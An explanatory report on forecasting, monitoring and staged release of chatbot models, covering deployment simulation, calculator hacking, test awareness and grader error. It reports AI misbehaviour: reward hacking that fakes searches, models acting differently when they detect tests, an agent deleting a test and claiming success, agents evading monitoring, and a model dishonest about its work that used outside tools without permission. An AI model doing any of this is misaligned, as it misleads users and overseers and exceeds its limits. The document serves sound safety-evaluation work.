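To compare forecasts formally, Williams and colleagues scored each one by how improbable it made the actual result. If graders found *K* cases in *N* live replies and the forecast rate was *p*, the score is

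−[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)] ÷ *N*

and lower is better. Deployment simulation scored better than the previous model's rates in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. Common behaviours weigh heavily in this average. The simulation's big win on lying about tools almost exactly cancelled its big loss on fabricated facts, and most of the remaining deficit came from calculator hacking.

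Williams and colleagues stress that simulation did better where it was most needed. In 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, the simulation's forecast was closer to the new rate than the previous rate was. This was true in only 3 of the 9 steadier categories. They attribute the difference partly to a constant bias in the simulation, which matters most when little else changes. But the comparison favours the simulation, because the categories that changed are the ones where "no change" was a bad forecast. Before a launch, nobody knows which categories those will be.

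The timing of the forecasts also deserves attention. The team registered its GPT-5.4 forecasts publicly on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the live results. Later it found and corrected two errors, one in the estimates from the difficult prompts and one in a GPT-5.2 rate that somebody had copied wrongly. Williams and colleagues report how each version did:

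| Forecasts | Beat difficult prompts | Beat previous model's rates |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) | 11 of 20 (p = 0.64) |
| 20 April, results unseen | 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) | 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) |
| After corrections | 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) | 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) |

Here *p* is the probability of an average advantage at least this large if the two methods were equally good. The forecasts that existed before the launch did not clearly beat either alternative. The final advantage over difficult prompts is modest, and the researchers say it should not count as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the results. The difficult prompts were also a weak baseline on this measure, because the team converted test scores into live rates by fitting a line for each category through only three earlier models.

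So a developer with live data from a previous model should probably record both expectations, the old rate and the simulated one. Where they agree, a very different live rate is a real surprise. Where they disagree, the team knows before the launch which behaviours to read about first. (How far a live rate must stray from a forecast before it justifies an alarm is a separate problem.)

### Calculator hacking

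The worst forecast was for a behaviour that first appeared with GPT-5.1. The model would use its web browsing tool to do a sum and behave as though it had searched for something. OpenAI calls this calculator hacking and classes it as reward hacking, in which a model learns to do what earns a high score in training instead of what its developers wanted. The sum may well be correct, but the user gets the impression that the model looked something up.

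For GPT-5.4, the simulation gave a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 turns, far below GPT-5.2's 11.0. The live rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Sampling error can't explain this gap. If the simulation used about 200,000 conversations, as many as the researchers had from GPT-5.2, a true rate of 35.2 would have produced about 70 cases, while the simulated rate corresponds to about three.

The gap between the replayed and live rates could have two causes. People might have talked to GPT-5.4 differently than to GPT-5.2, making the old conversations a poor guide. Or the simulation might have differed from the real ChatGPT in a way that changed the model's behaviour. To separate these, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own live conversations. Because these contained the messages users had actually sent to GPT-5.4, any remaining gap had to come from the simulated environment. They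 also compared GPT-5.4's replays of old conversations with its replays of new ones to isolate the effect of the change in conversations.

The environment was the main cause of the error for calculator hacking and of most of the other large errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect that the main fault was in their software for generating replies, which differed from ChatGPT's, and they have since addressed this. It makes sense that calculator hacking was affected most, since it involves misusing a browser and so must depend on how the browser works. If their diagnosis is right, later forecasts should be considerably better, but the fix still needs to be tested on a new forecast.

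Calculator hacking is also the method's best success. The researchers' audit of a simulated launch of GPT-5.1 found this behaviour, which nobody had been tracking and which did not appear in the old conversations, so OpenAI could have known about it before the release. The evidence is thin because this is a single case, the behaviour was fairly common, and the team ran the audit with hindsight. An audit of GPT-5.4's live conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. The team concluded that no new kind was occurring more than about 3 times per 100,000 turns, but this assumes that the audit catches everything that appears at least ten times in 700,000 conversations.

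### Whether models recognise tests

Another possible advantage of forecasting from old conversations is that the model is less likely to notice it is being tested than in ordinary tests. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own earlier work and asked whether each came from real use or from a test. It judged 5.38% of live conversations and 5.12% of simulated ones to be tests, compared with between 98.9% and 100% in each of six groups of ordinary tests.

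The clues were mostly obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to put the answer in a file called solution.py. The live conversations that GPT-5.2 mistook for tests came largely from people trying out the model or wanting help with schoolwork.

A model may be able to spot a test when asked but not think about it unprompted. The researchers also searched the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it replies, for statements that somebody was testing its alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend). They found such statements in 26.8% of tests for scheming and 1.2% of tests for reward hacking, but in only 0.018% of live conversations and 0.007% of simulated ones. One reply in a discussion of the forum version by Williams and colleagues named tool errors as a trigger, such as when a file has changed since the model last looked at it. Fewer such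 errors in the simulation might explain why its rate was lower than the live one.

In this comparison, GPT-5.2 simulated conversations by replaying its own. A pre-launch forecast has to use another model's conversations, and the new model might detect that the earlier replies differ in style from its own.

Newer models still recognise tests. According to the news site Forkast, the safety organisation Apollo Research found that 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test, compared with 43% from an earlier GPT-5.5 version. The fall is hard to interpret because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

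A model that thinks it is being tested may behave better than it would after launch, but it may also behave worse. OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that awareness of being tested had already influenced the results of alignment tests. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how AI agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable live situations. All six models they studied did worse in the tests.

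Models may have been guessing wrongly about what the test was for. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose shifted its performance substantially in one direction, and telling it a wrong purpose shifted it in the other. As a hypothetical example, an agent might mistake a restriction for part of a puzzle that it is supposed to get around.

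A model can look safer or more dangerous in a test than it is, depending on how it interprets the test. This is harder for developers to allow for than a consistent bias, such as scores that are always too good. Developers still need tests for rare and severe failures, which rarely appear in a random sample, but they cannot use a good score to estimate how often something will go wrong in ordinary use. For that, they have to examine ordinary use itself, through simulation before launch and direct observation after it.

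### What outsiders can do with public conversations

Academics and government institutes cannot repeat the study exactly, because only OpenAI has OpenAI's conversations, but they can replay conversations from public datasets. WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users agreed to publication in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

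The WildChat estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates from OpenAI's own recent data. They correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is better than one might expect from data two or three years out of date, but the estimates would not reliably detect a doubling in the rate of misbehaviour.

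Outsiders also cannot read the models' full chain of thought, which the graders use to judge, for example, whether a model knew it was making something up. When the graders could not see it, the average error for such categories was 3.1-fold rather than 2.5-fold, a difference that could be due to chance.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports further results from a slightly different set of models. WildChat conversations elicited calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to that in live use, so old public conversations can reveal a habit that no model had when people wrote them. They were much less useful for the six categories most closely tied to agents and tools, where errors were about 37 times as large as for the other categories. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% were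 only a greeting.

Public data also allows comparisons between companies, which do not share private conversations with one another. Sheahan and Carroll collected replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts from 15 models by four developers and had GPT-5.4 mark any reply it considered misaligned. For the 11 models that also appeared in results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates high-stakes scenarios, the two rankings were almost identical. Everyday conversations may be some guide to how models behave when the stakes are high, or Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect everyday faults. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which. They acknowledge that GPT-5.4 may favour other OpenAI models. They got nearly the same order when they used o3 as the judge, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and could share that bias.

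An outsider can therefore get a rough idea of which failures are common in a model and how it compares with others. A new company with no users could do the same. Neither can check the forecast, however, because that takes live conversations. OpenAI could measure how far off WildChat was only because it had private figures to compare it with. An outsider also needs early access to the model to forecast anything before launch.

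Better public data on coding agents is beginning to appear. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real sessions, some from the public dataset SWE-chat and some from the research organisation Transluce's own work. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of sessions and evaded monitoring in about 2%. In one session, an agent deleted a test that it could not convert, then announced that it had converted the set of tests.

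### What a forecast will miss

The most obvious limitation of simulations is that they can miss rare failures. OpenAI does not expect its simulations to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million has less than a 10% chance of containing one case (1 − 0.9999999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095). Developers can oversample the kinds of conversation in which the failure is more likely and correct for this afterwards, but they first have to know which kinds those are.

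When OpenAI connected ChatGPT to users' iCloud mail and calendars in October 2026, no earlier conversation could show how people would use the connection or what the model would do with it. What people ask also changes when there are no new features. Williams and colleagues used several weeks of old conversations, but because rates varied so much within a single deployment, they now think the most recent ones would have been a better guide. Their live measurements for GPT-5.4 left out the first week, so they do not show how accurate forecasts are in the first few days.

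Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because they act on things outside the conversation. An unreleased model with access to real files and services could do the damage that the simulation is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model make up the tools' responses, and tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. When GPT-5.4 was given a real and a simulated session and asked to pick the real one, it at first chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the tool-simulating model the original session, a copy of the code as it had been at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. The share rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

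This is promising, although a different judge might detect things that GPT-5.4 misses. OpenAI has continued with the approach in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which includes forecasts from internal coding traffic.

A forecast can also match the measured live rate when both are wrong. If a grader misses half of all replies that encourage emotional reliance, both in simulation and in live use, the two rates will agree but the true rate will be twice as high. Comparing a forecast with live results tests the simulation but not the grader, so people have to check the grader separately against their own reading of the replies. The danger is greatest for deception, because graders often recognise it from the model's chain of thought. If future models show less of their reasoning, both measured rates could fall while the deception continues.

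## Releasing to more users in stages

Conversations with an earlier model can't show how people will react to a new one. In a staged release, the developer gives the system to larger and larger groups and decides before each expansion whether to continue. A failure the developer didn't predict may then reach hundreds of people instead of millions.

### From hidden copy to full release

Software companies released programs in stages long before chatbots. The table shows a typical order, though developers often skip or merge stages. There is little evidence on who should be able to stop an AI release, or on what grounds, so the last two columns are recommendations based on judgement.

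| Stage | Who is exposed | What to measure | Who may stop it | Reasons to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unseen | Nobody, if the replies go nowhere | Crashes, delays, rates of known misbehaviour | The engineers running the test | Rates far above the forecast |
| Staff use | Employees, and anyone their agents affect | Staff complaints, flags from automated monitors | The safety team | An agent goes beyond its instructions |
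| Opt-in test group | Volunteers or selected customers | Reported failures, behaviour in long conversations | The safety team | One severe failure, or a kind nobody expected |
| Small random share | Perhaps 1% of users, who didn't ask for it | Rates in this group and among everyone else | Whoever is on duty, without asking permission | A rate passes a limit set in advance |
| Wider shares | For example 5%, 25%, then everyone | The same rates, rarer failures, new attacks | Whoever is on duty; a senior manager approves each enlargement | The same limits, or more reports than staff can read |

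In shadow mode, the product sends the new model a copy of each user's message and a grader labels its reply, but the user sees only the old model's answer. This resembles deployment simulation, except that it uses today's requests and the real servers. That is an advantage because a faulty imitation of ChatGPT's environment caused most of OpenAI's worst forecasts. But the user's next message still responds to the old model, so the developer can't see where a conversation with the new one would have led. When the models are agents, the developer also has to block the new model's actions or fake their results, because otherwise both models could email a customer the same invoice.

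Employees are usually the first people to hold real conversations with the model. They can describe a problem precisely and often find its cause. But technology workers mostly ask for code and documents, and few of them are teenagers or struggling to pay rent. With agents, people outside the company may also be at risk. OpenAI tightened its controls on training and evaluation in 2026 after its agents acted against Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and had not volunteered to take part in any testing.

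Volunteers use a system for purposes that no employee would think of, and they have agreed to put up with mistakes. But they also tend to like new technology. Someone who signs up to test a chatbot probably knows that chatbots make things up, and may not bother to report an invented fact that would mislead somebody else.

Releasing to a random share of users avoids this problem because chance decides who gets the new version. The users who stay on the old version also give the developer a good baseline. If an election or the start of the school year changes what people ask, it affects both groups, so a difference between them probably comes from the model. The developer should assign each user to one version, since assigning each message separately would switch models in the middle of a conversation.

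Even a well-run comparison can mislead if it measures the wrong thing. For example, OpenAI's small-scale test of the flattering GPT-4o update looked favourable. Before each stage begins, the developer should also write down the reasons for which it would stop the release, because a team that has already announced a launch date will be tempted to explain away a bad figure.

### How much use a stage needs

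After *n* turns without a failure, the true rate could still be about 3/*n*, a result that statisticians call the rule of three. It also works in reverse. If turns are independent, a team needs about 3/*p* of them for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure of rate *p*. (The 3 is −ln 0.05, rounded up.)

Graders miss some failures, so the team needs more turns. If the grader catches a share *s* of failures, the team sees them at a rate of *ps* and needs about 3/(*ps*) turns.

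| True failure rate | Turns needed, perfect grader | Turns needed, grader that catches half |
|---|---|---|
| 35 per 100,000 | about 8,600 | about 17,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 60 million |

Suppose a chatbot handles 10 million turns a day, and its developer releases a new version to 1% of users, who generate 100,000 turns a day. If the developer grades every turn, it needs about 8,600 turns, or two hours of use, for a 95% chance of seeing a failure about as common as calculator hacking in GPT-5.4. For a failure that happens once in 10 million turns, it needs 30 million turns, which take 300 days at this stage and three days after a full release. A small stage therefore can't rule out such a rare failure. If the failure could be catastrophic, the developer needs other protection, such as targeted tests or limits on what the model can do.

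Seeing one failure is also much easier than measuring a rate. Suppose the old version fails 11 times per 100,000 turns and the team wants to know whether the new one's rate has reached 35. In 50,000 turns, the team would expect 5.5 failures at the old rate and 17.5 at the new one. If it stops the release at 11 or more failures, it will stop a version that still has the old rate about 2.5% of the time and catch the increase about 96% of the time. In only 8,600 turns, it would expect about one failure at the old rate and three at the new one, which is too small a difference to rely on.

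Real turns aren't independent. Twenty enthusiasts can easily produce 8,600 turns, but some failures happen only with a certain kind of user, such as someone in the middle of a manic episode. If one person in 1,000 is of that kind, the stage needs about 3,000 randomly chosen users to have a 95% chance of including one, however many turns each one produces.

Releasing to a small share of users first limits the number of failures that happen before the developer notices a problem, because grading turns or having a person decide what to do usually takes longer than collecting the turns. If the developer could grade every turn the moment it happened, a small stage would only slow everything down, since noticing a failure takes the same number of turns however many people have the system. Suppose the team can check 1,000 turns an hour, whatever the size of the audience, so that checking 8,600 turns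 takes about 8.6 hours. In that time, a failure rate of 35 per 100,000 would produce about 1,250 failures if the whole public had the new version, and about 13 if 1% of users had it.

### Bing Chat's limited preview

Microsoft tried a form of staged release in 2023, seven years after Tay. On 7 February it announced a chatbot in its Bing search engine, built on an OpenAI model, and opened it to a limited group of people from a waiting list.

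On 15 February, Microsoft's Bing team published a blog post about the chatbot's first week. Testers in more than 169 countries had used it, and 71% of their ratings of its answers were positive. But in sessions of 15 or more questions, it could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies that were unhelpful or in the wrong tone. The team thought that long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that it sometimes copied the user's tone. The team also admitted that it had not fully foreseen people chatting with a search engine for entertainment.

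The next day, the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose published a roughly two-hour conversation in which the chatbot called itself Sydney, said it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. On 17 February, Microsoft limited users to five turns per session and 50 per day. It explained that most people found their answer within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Four days later it raised the limits to six and 60, and it kept raising them over the following months.

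Conversations of 50 or more messages were common enough in the preview that, by the rule of three, a random sample of 300 conversations would have had a 95% chance of including one. Microsoft's earlier testers may have used the chatbot as a search engine, asking a question or two at a time.

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that it would have been impossible to discover these things in the lab. He may have been right about the lab, but Microsoft had also run public trials of an earlier chatbot called Sydney in India. In November 2022, somebody complained on a Microsoft support forum that Sydney was rude and misbehaving. The earlier chatbot may have used a different model, so the complaint doesn't prove that Microsoft could have predicted Roose's conversation. An early stage helps only if somebody reads the complaints and passes them on to the people who decide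 about the next stage.

The preview limited the harm because Microsoft found the problem and put a crude but sensible restriction in place within ten days, while most people were still on the waiting list. The problem still embarrassed the company, since millions of people without access to the chatbot could read about it.

### What small stages miss

People who want to break a chatbot do better when they work together. If 50 of them trade tricks on a forum while 1% of users have the new model, there is about a 60% chance that none of the 50 has it. If only one does, the others can't confirm or improve a trick. After a full release, thousands of people may copy a successful trick from one screenshot, and the failure rate may rise within hours although the model hasn't changed. For failures that people provoke on purpose, the rate measured in a small stage is therefore likely to be lower than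 the rate after full release. Paying skilled attackers to work as a team before the release can partly make up for this.

Harms that take months to develop won't appear in a two-week stage, however many users it includes. One remedy is to leave a small random group on the old version for several months after everyone else has moved, and then compare the two groups. The people in that group have to wait for any improvements, and the developer must keep two versions running.

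Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, points out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* (2026) that testing AI agents individually does not always predict how a group of them will behave, and that the size of the group can change the outcome. In a 1% release, the new agents will rarely interact with one another. A developer could first test large numbers of them together in a closed environment, but it would again be difficult to make that environment realistic.

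### How OpenAI released its models in late 2026

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 happened in stages. In August, OpenAI had paused parts of its work on the model over cybersecurity concerns, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). It then required the model to pass alignment tests before staff could use it as a coding agent. OpenAI restricted the model's use at first, then made it more widely available inside the company. Automated monitors watched all of the model's tool use and could page people with the power to stop the work.

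OpenAI reports that staff had Astra for weeks before the launch. Some customers also had it early, including the design company Canva (Mitchell, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra for paid ChatGPT users*). On 3 September, OpenAI opened the model to selected organisations, with paying ChatGPT users and developers to follow "in the coming days" (Axios, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). OpenAI kept the most powerful cybersecurity features for a small group of trusted testers.

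The staff stage seems to have been useful. OpenAI says that its experience with internal use shaped the safeguards for the public release, including a monitoring system modelled on the internal one. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that this system covers all outside use in which Astra works with tools, and that it requires significant computing power.

Giving vetted organisations access first was mainly a way to prevent misuse, which makes sense for a model that can find and exploit unknown security flaws by itself. It is less useful for estimating how the model will behave with the general public, because a teenager's requests are very different from a cybersecurity company's.

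On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Associated Press). *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026, Wall Street Journal) reported that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but worse in two respects. It was not always honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it continued tasks without asking permission, at times using outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

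OpenAI had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October, and Zeff writes that researchers raised their concerns during internal testing. So the public did not have the model, and OpenAI had nothing to withdraw. Some of OpenAI's researchers evidently had access. It is unclear whether other staff were using the model for everyday work, or whether any outside company had early access, as Canva did with GPT-6 Astra.

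The decision is good evidence that a developer will sometimes stop at an early stage, even with a launch only weeks away, but weaker evidence for releasing to users in stages, because the problems turned up in alignment tests before any such stage began. Fazl Barez, who leads the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, welcomed the decision in the Science Media Centre's collection but said such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process. Baronchelli agreed with holding the model back, but said the published information did not show how likely it was to cause harm.

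OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users could all use it in ChatGPT Work and Codex from that day. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on OpenAI's safety documentation, notes that staff had used the model beforehand under controls similar to those for outside users. The model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. This sounds related to the dishonesty in GPT-6.1 Astra, though it may be much milder. An outsider can't easily tell whether the new model met the standard for release comfortably or only just.

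### The cost of waiting

Each stage keeps a new model from people who would benefit from it. The most obvious drawback is inconvenience. The design company ZURB reports that many paying subscribers could not use GPT-6 Astra at first, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for a "messy rollout" without giving a firm date. The head of Codex offered subscribers one reset for every day they waited. Users waited somewhat longer because of the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra. If it had come out in October as planned, they would have had it between two and a half and seven weeks before GPT-6.2 Astra.

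Delay can also be dangerous, because the new model may be safer than the old one. In OpenAI's own tests of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions for an AI agent in a web page or document, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 3.77% to 0.21% with GPT-6 Astra. Real attackers may do better, but users who had to wait for Astra were probably more exposed in the meantime.

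A made-up example shows how one might weigh the risk of delay against the risk of a hidden fault. Suppose a chatbot answers a million health questions a day. The old version gives dangerous advice in 20 of every 100,000 answers and the new one in 10, so each day of delay leads to about 100 additional dangerous answers. Suppose also that the new version has a 5% chance of a hidden fault, which would cause 10,000 dangerous answers before anyone stopped it in a full release, or 100 in a release to 1% of users. Releasing to 1% of users first then prevents 5% × 9,900 = 495 dangerous answers on average, which justifies a delay of up to about five days.

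The example suggests that developers should set the length of a stage by what they still expect to learn from it, although nobody knows the 5% in advance, and a simple count gives too little weight to faults that kill people or can't be undone. For common failures, a 1% release of a popular chatbot may provide enough data within a day, if the developer can grade it that fast. Keeping the other 99% waiting another month makes sense only if the developer is looking for something that takes a month to appear, or if the reviewers haven't caught up.

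## Reading and scoring a chatbot's conversations

How long each stage of a release has to last depends largely on how fast the developer can read and score conversations. People can read only a small part of the traffic, and graders make mistakes, so the developer has to decide which conversations to look at and how far to trust the results.

In an invented example, a woman tells a chatbot that her son is allergic to peanuts and asks for help with his birthday party. They plan games, invitations and a cake. Twelve messages later she asks for a dip for the vegetables, and the chatbot gives her a recipe for satay sauce, whose main ingredient is peanuts.

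### What the developer keeps and leaves out

Monitoring starts with a log, which should record the text of the conversation, the version of the model that replied, the system prompt, anything the chatbot retrieved from memory, its tool use and any reaction from the user. Without the version, reviewers can't tell whether the new model or the old one suggested satay. Large services often keep these records in different places, and Rao and colleagues list fragmented logging among the barriers to monitoring. If the woman mentioned her allergy last month and the chatbot stored it in memory, a reviewer who has only today's text will see an ordinary recipe.

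The developer then leaves out conversations that it may not examine or has promised not to. These exclusions can differ by purpose. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) explains that Anthropic's studies of how people use Claude exclude business customers. Anthropic's safety investigations also cover part of the traffic from businesses that build on Claude through its programming interface, but not certain accounts, such as those of trusted organisations whose agreements bar Anthropic from retaining data.

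Any rate the developer calculates describes only the conversations it examines. Suppose a failure happens 10 times per 100,000 turns in the 60% of traffic the developer examines, and 40 times per 100,000 turns in the rest. The developer will report a rate of 10 per 100,000, although the overall rate is 22 per 100,000.

### Three ways to choose conversations

A uniform sample gives every turn the same chance of selection. It is the simplest way to estimate prevalence, because the share of failures in the sample is an unbiased estimate of the share in the traffic. However, it is inefficient for finding rare failures. If a failure happens 10 times per 100,000 turns, a sample of 10,000 turns contains one case on average.

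The developer also has to choose between sampling turns and sampling conversations. A random draw of turns is 25 times as likely to pick a turn from a 50-turn conversation as from a two-turn one. That is right for estimating the share of turns that contain a given behavior, but it would distort an estimate of the share of conversations that do.

A risk-weighted sample takes more from the traffic where failures are likely. Suppose a chatbot handles 10 million turns a day, of which 1,000 contain a certain failure. A cheap filter marks 1% of the turns as risky, and these include 800 of the failures. The developer can afford to have people read 10,000 turns and splits them equally:

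| | Turns | Failures | Turns read | Failures found, on average | Turns that each one read stands for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked as risky | 100,000 | 800 | 5,000 | 40 | 20 |
| Everything else | 9,900,000 | 200 | 5,000 | 0.1 | 1,980 |

The readers find about 40 failures instead of one. But 40 in 10,000 is 400 per 100,000, which is 40 times the true rate, so the developer has to reweight the failures. Each one found among the risky turns counts as 20, and each one found elsewhere counts as 1,980.

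Reweighting gives an estimate that is correct on average but usually wrong on any given day. On about nine days in ten, the readers find no failures outside the risky group, and the estimate is around 800, or 8 per 100,000. On most of the remaining days they find one, and the estimate rises to about 2,780. This variation comes entirely from failures that the filter missed, so a risk-weighted sample is excellent for collecting examples, but how well it measures prevalence depends on the filter. Many developers will want a uniform sample as well.

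User reports can be faster than either. The woman might notice the peanuts and click the thumbs-down button within a minute, long before a reviewer would see her conversation in a sample. But a user who doesn't know what satay contains won't report anything. A participant in the workshops held by Rao and colleagues thought that most people would ignore automated requests for feedback, and that only unhappy users would answer. The number of reports also doesn't measure how common a failure is. If reports double, the failure may have become twice as common, or somebody may have posted a screenshot that encouraged others to complain. The developer can search for cases similar to the reported one, then use a uniform sample to estimate how common they are.

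### What a grader's flag is worth

Two numbers describe a grader's errors. *Sensitivity* is the share of real failures that it flags, and *specificity* is the share of harmless turns that it correctly leaves alone. A grader with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity sounds very accurate. Suppose it scores 100,000 turns, of which 10 contain a real failure:

- It flags 9 of the 10 real failures.
- It also flags 0.1% of the 99,990 harmless turns, which is about 100.

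That makes about 109 flags, of which only 9 are real. A developer who reports the flagged rate will overstate the problem almost elevenfold. The flagged rate also hides changes. If the true rate doubles to 20 per 100,000, the number of flags rises only from 109 to 118.

The standard correction dates from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on medical screening, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to AI graders. The flagged rate is the sum of the correct flags and the false ones:

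flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.00109 + 0.999 − 1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.999 − 1) = 0.00009 ÷ 0.899, or about 10 per 100,000.

For common behaviours the correction is often small. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) looked for security vulnerabilities in skills, which are add-on packages for AI agents. Its classifier had a sensitivity of 82.5% and a specificity of 94.2%, considerably worse than the grader above. It flagged 26.1% of skills, and the correction raised this only to 26.5%, because the missed cases and false flags nearly cancelled out. If the same classifier looked for something present in 10 of 100,000 cases, it would raise about 5,800 flags, about 8 of them real.

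The correction is fragile for rare behaviours because it subtracts two nearly equal numbers, the flagged rate and the rate of false flags. A tiny error in the second can swamp the difference. Here is what the developer in the example would calculate with slightly wrong values for the grader's specificity:

| Specificity assumed | Corrected rate per 100,000 turns |
|---|---|
| 99.95% | 66 |
| 99.90% (the true value) | 10 |
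| 99.88% | −12 |

The last result is impossible. An error in the sensitivity distorts the result much less. A developer who assumed 80% instead of 90% would get 11.

Developers learn a grader's specificity by having people label a calibration set and comparing the labels. Lee and colleagues give the standard error of the corrected rate as approximately

√[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *θ*)² *q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + *θ*² *q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁] ÷ (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

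where *p* is the flagged rate among *n* graded turns, *θ* is the corrected rate, *q*₀ is the specificity, *q*₁ is the sensitivity, and people have labelled *m*₀ harmless turns and *m*₁ failures. When *θ* is tiny, the third term almost vanishes and the second usually dominates.

Suppose the grader scores 100,000 turns and people have labelled 10,000 harmless turns and 100 failures. If the true failure rate is 10 per 100,000 turns, the 95% margin of error is about 73 per 100,000. To reduce that margin to 5 per 100,000, people would have to label nearly two million harmless turns, even if the grader could score unlimited traffic.

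Small calibration sets give imprecise estimates even when the behaviour is common. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) applied the correction to a comparison between two groups of replies, with 48 labelled examples in each group. The corrected difference could have been anything from −15 to +20 percentage points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) states that a calibration set can be used for several models only if the grader makes the same errors with all of them. A newly launched model may break this condition by writing in a style that triggers more false flags.

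For a rare behaviour, it is usually better to have people read everything the grader flags. In the example, they would read 109 turns, find 9 failures and divide that number by the grader's sensitivity to get an estimate of 10 per 100,000. Chance alone would give a range of about 5 to 19, far narrower than the range from the formula. The estimate no longer depends on the grader's specificity, because people have removed the false flags.

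The grader's sensitivity is still hard to measure, because the failures it misses are scattered among almost 100,000 unflagged turns. A risk-weighted sample can help find them, or the developer can plant known failures and count how many the grader flags. Planted failures are probably easier to spot than real ones, so planting is likely to overstate the sensitivity.

### OpenAI's figures on users in distress

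The most widely quoted figures about rare events in chatbot conversations come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which appeared on 27 October 2025. It gives initial estimates of how often users show signs of serious distress:

| Possible sign | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
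| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so the first figure corresponds to over a million people a week, as Çelebi pointed out in *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025). The groups overlap, so the rows can't be added up. In the first row, the share of users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts in general.

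These figures describe the users. They don't show how many of these people got a bad reply or whether ChatGPT contributed to their distress.

To measure the rates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, describing what such conversations look like and how the model should respond. Outside mental health experts reviewed its definitions. OpenAI then used an automated system to look for matching conversations in live traffic. The announcement doesn't give the size of the sample or the system's sensitivity and specificity. It warns that the estimates may "change materially", and a footnote explains that a test for a disease affecting one person in 10,000 may flag more healthy people than sick ones even if it is highly accurate.

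OpenAI's figure for messages with signs of psychosis or mania is also one in 10,000, the same as the true rate in the worked example above. If this 0.01% is simply the share of messages that the system flagged, the system's specificity must be at least about 99.99%, because otherwise false flags alone would exceed 0.01% of messages. But OpenAI may have corrected the figure or had people check the flags.

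The share of users is even more sensitive to false flags, because each message a user sends is another chance for one. Suppose the specificity is 99.99% for each message and errors are independent. Somebody who sends 20 harmless messages in a week has a 0.2% chance of at least one false flag (1 − 0.9999²⁰ ≈ 0.002), which is higher than any of the published shares of users. OpenAI must have done better, perhaps by scoring whole conversations or requiring explicit signs. The figures are good evidence that very many people bring serious distress to ChatGPT, but weak evidence of exactly how many.

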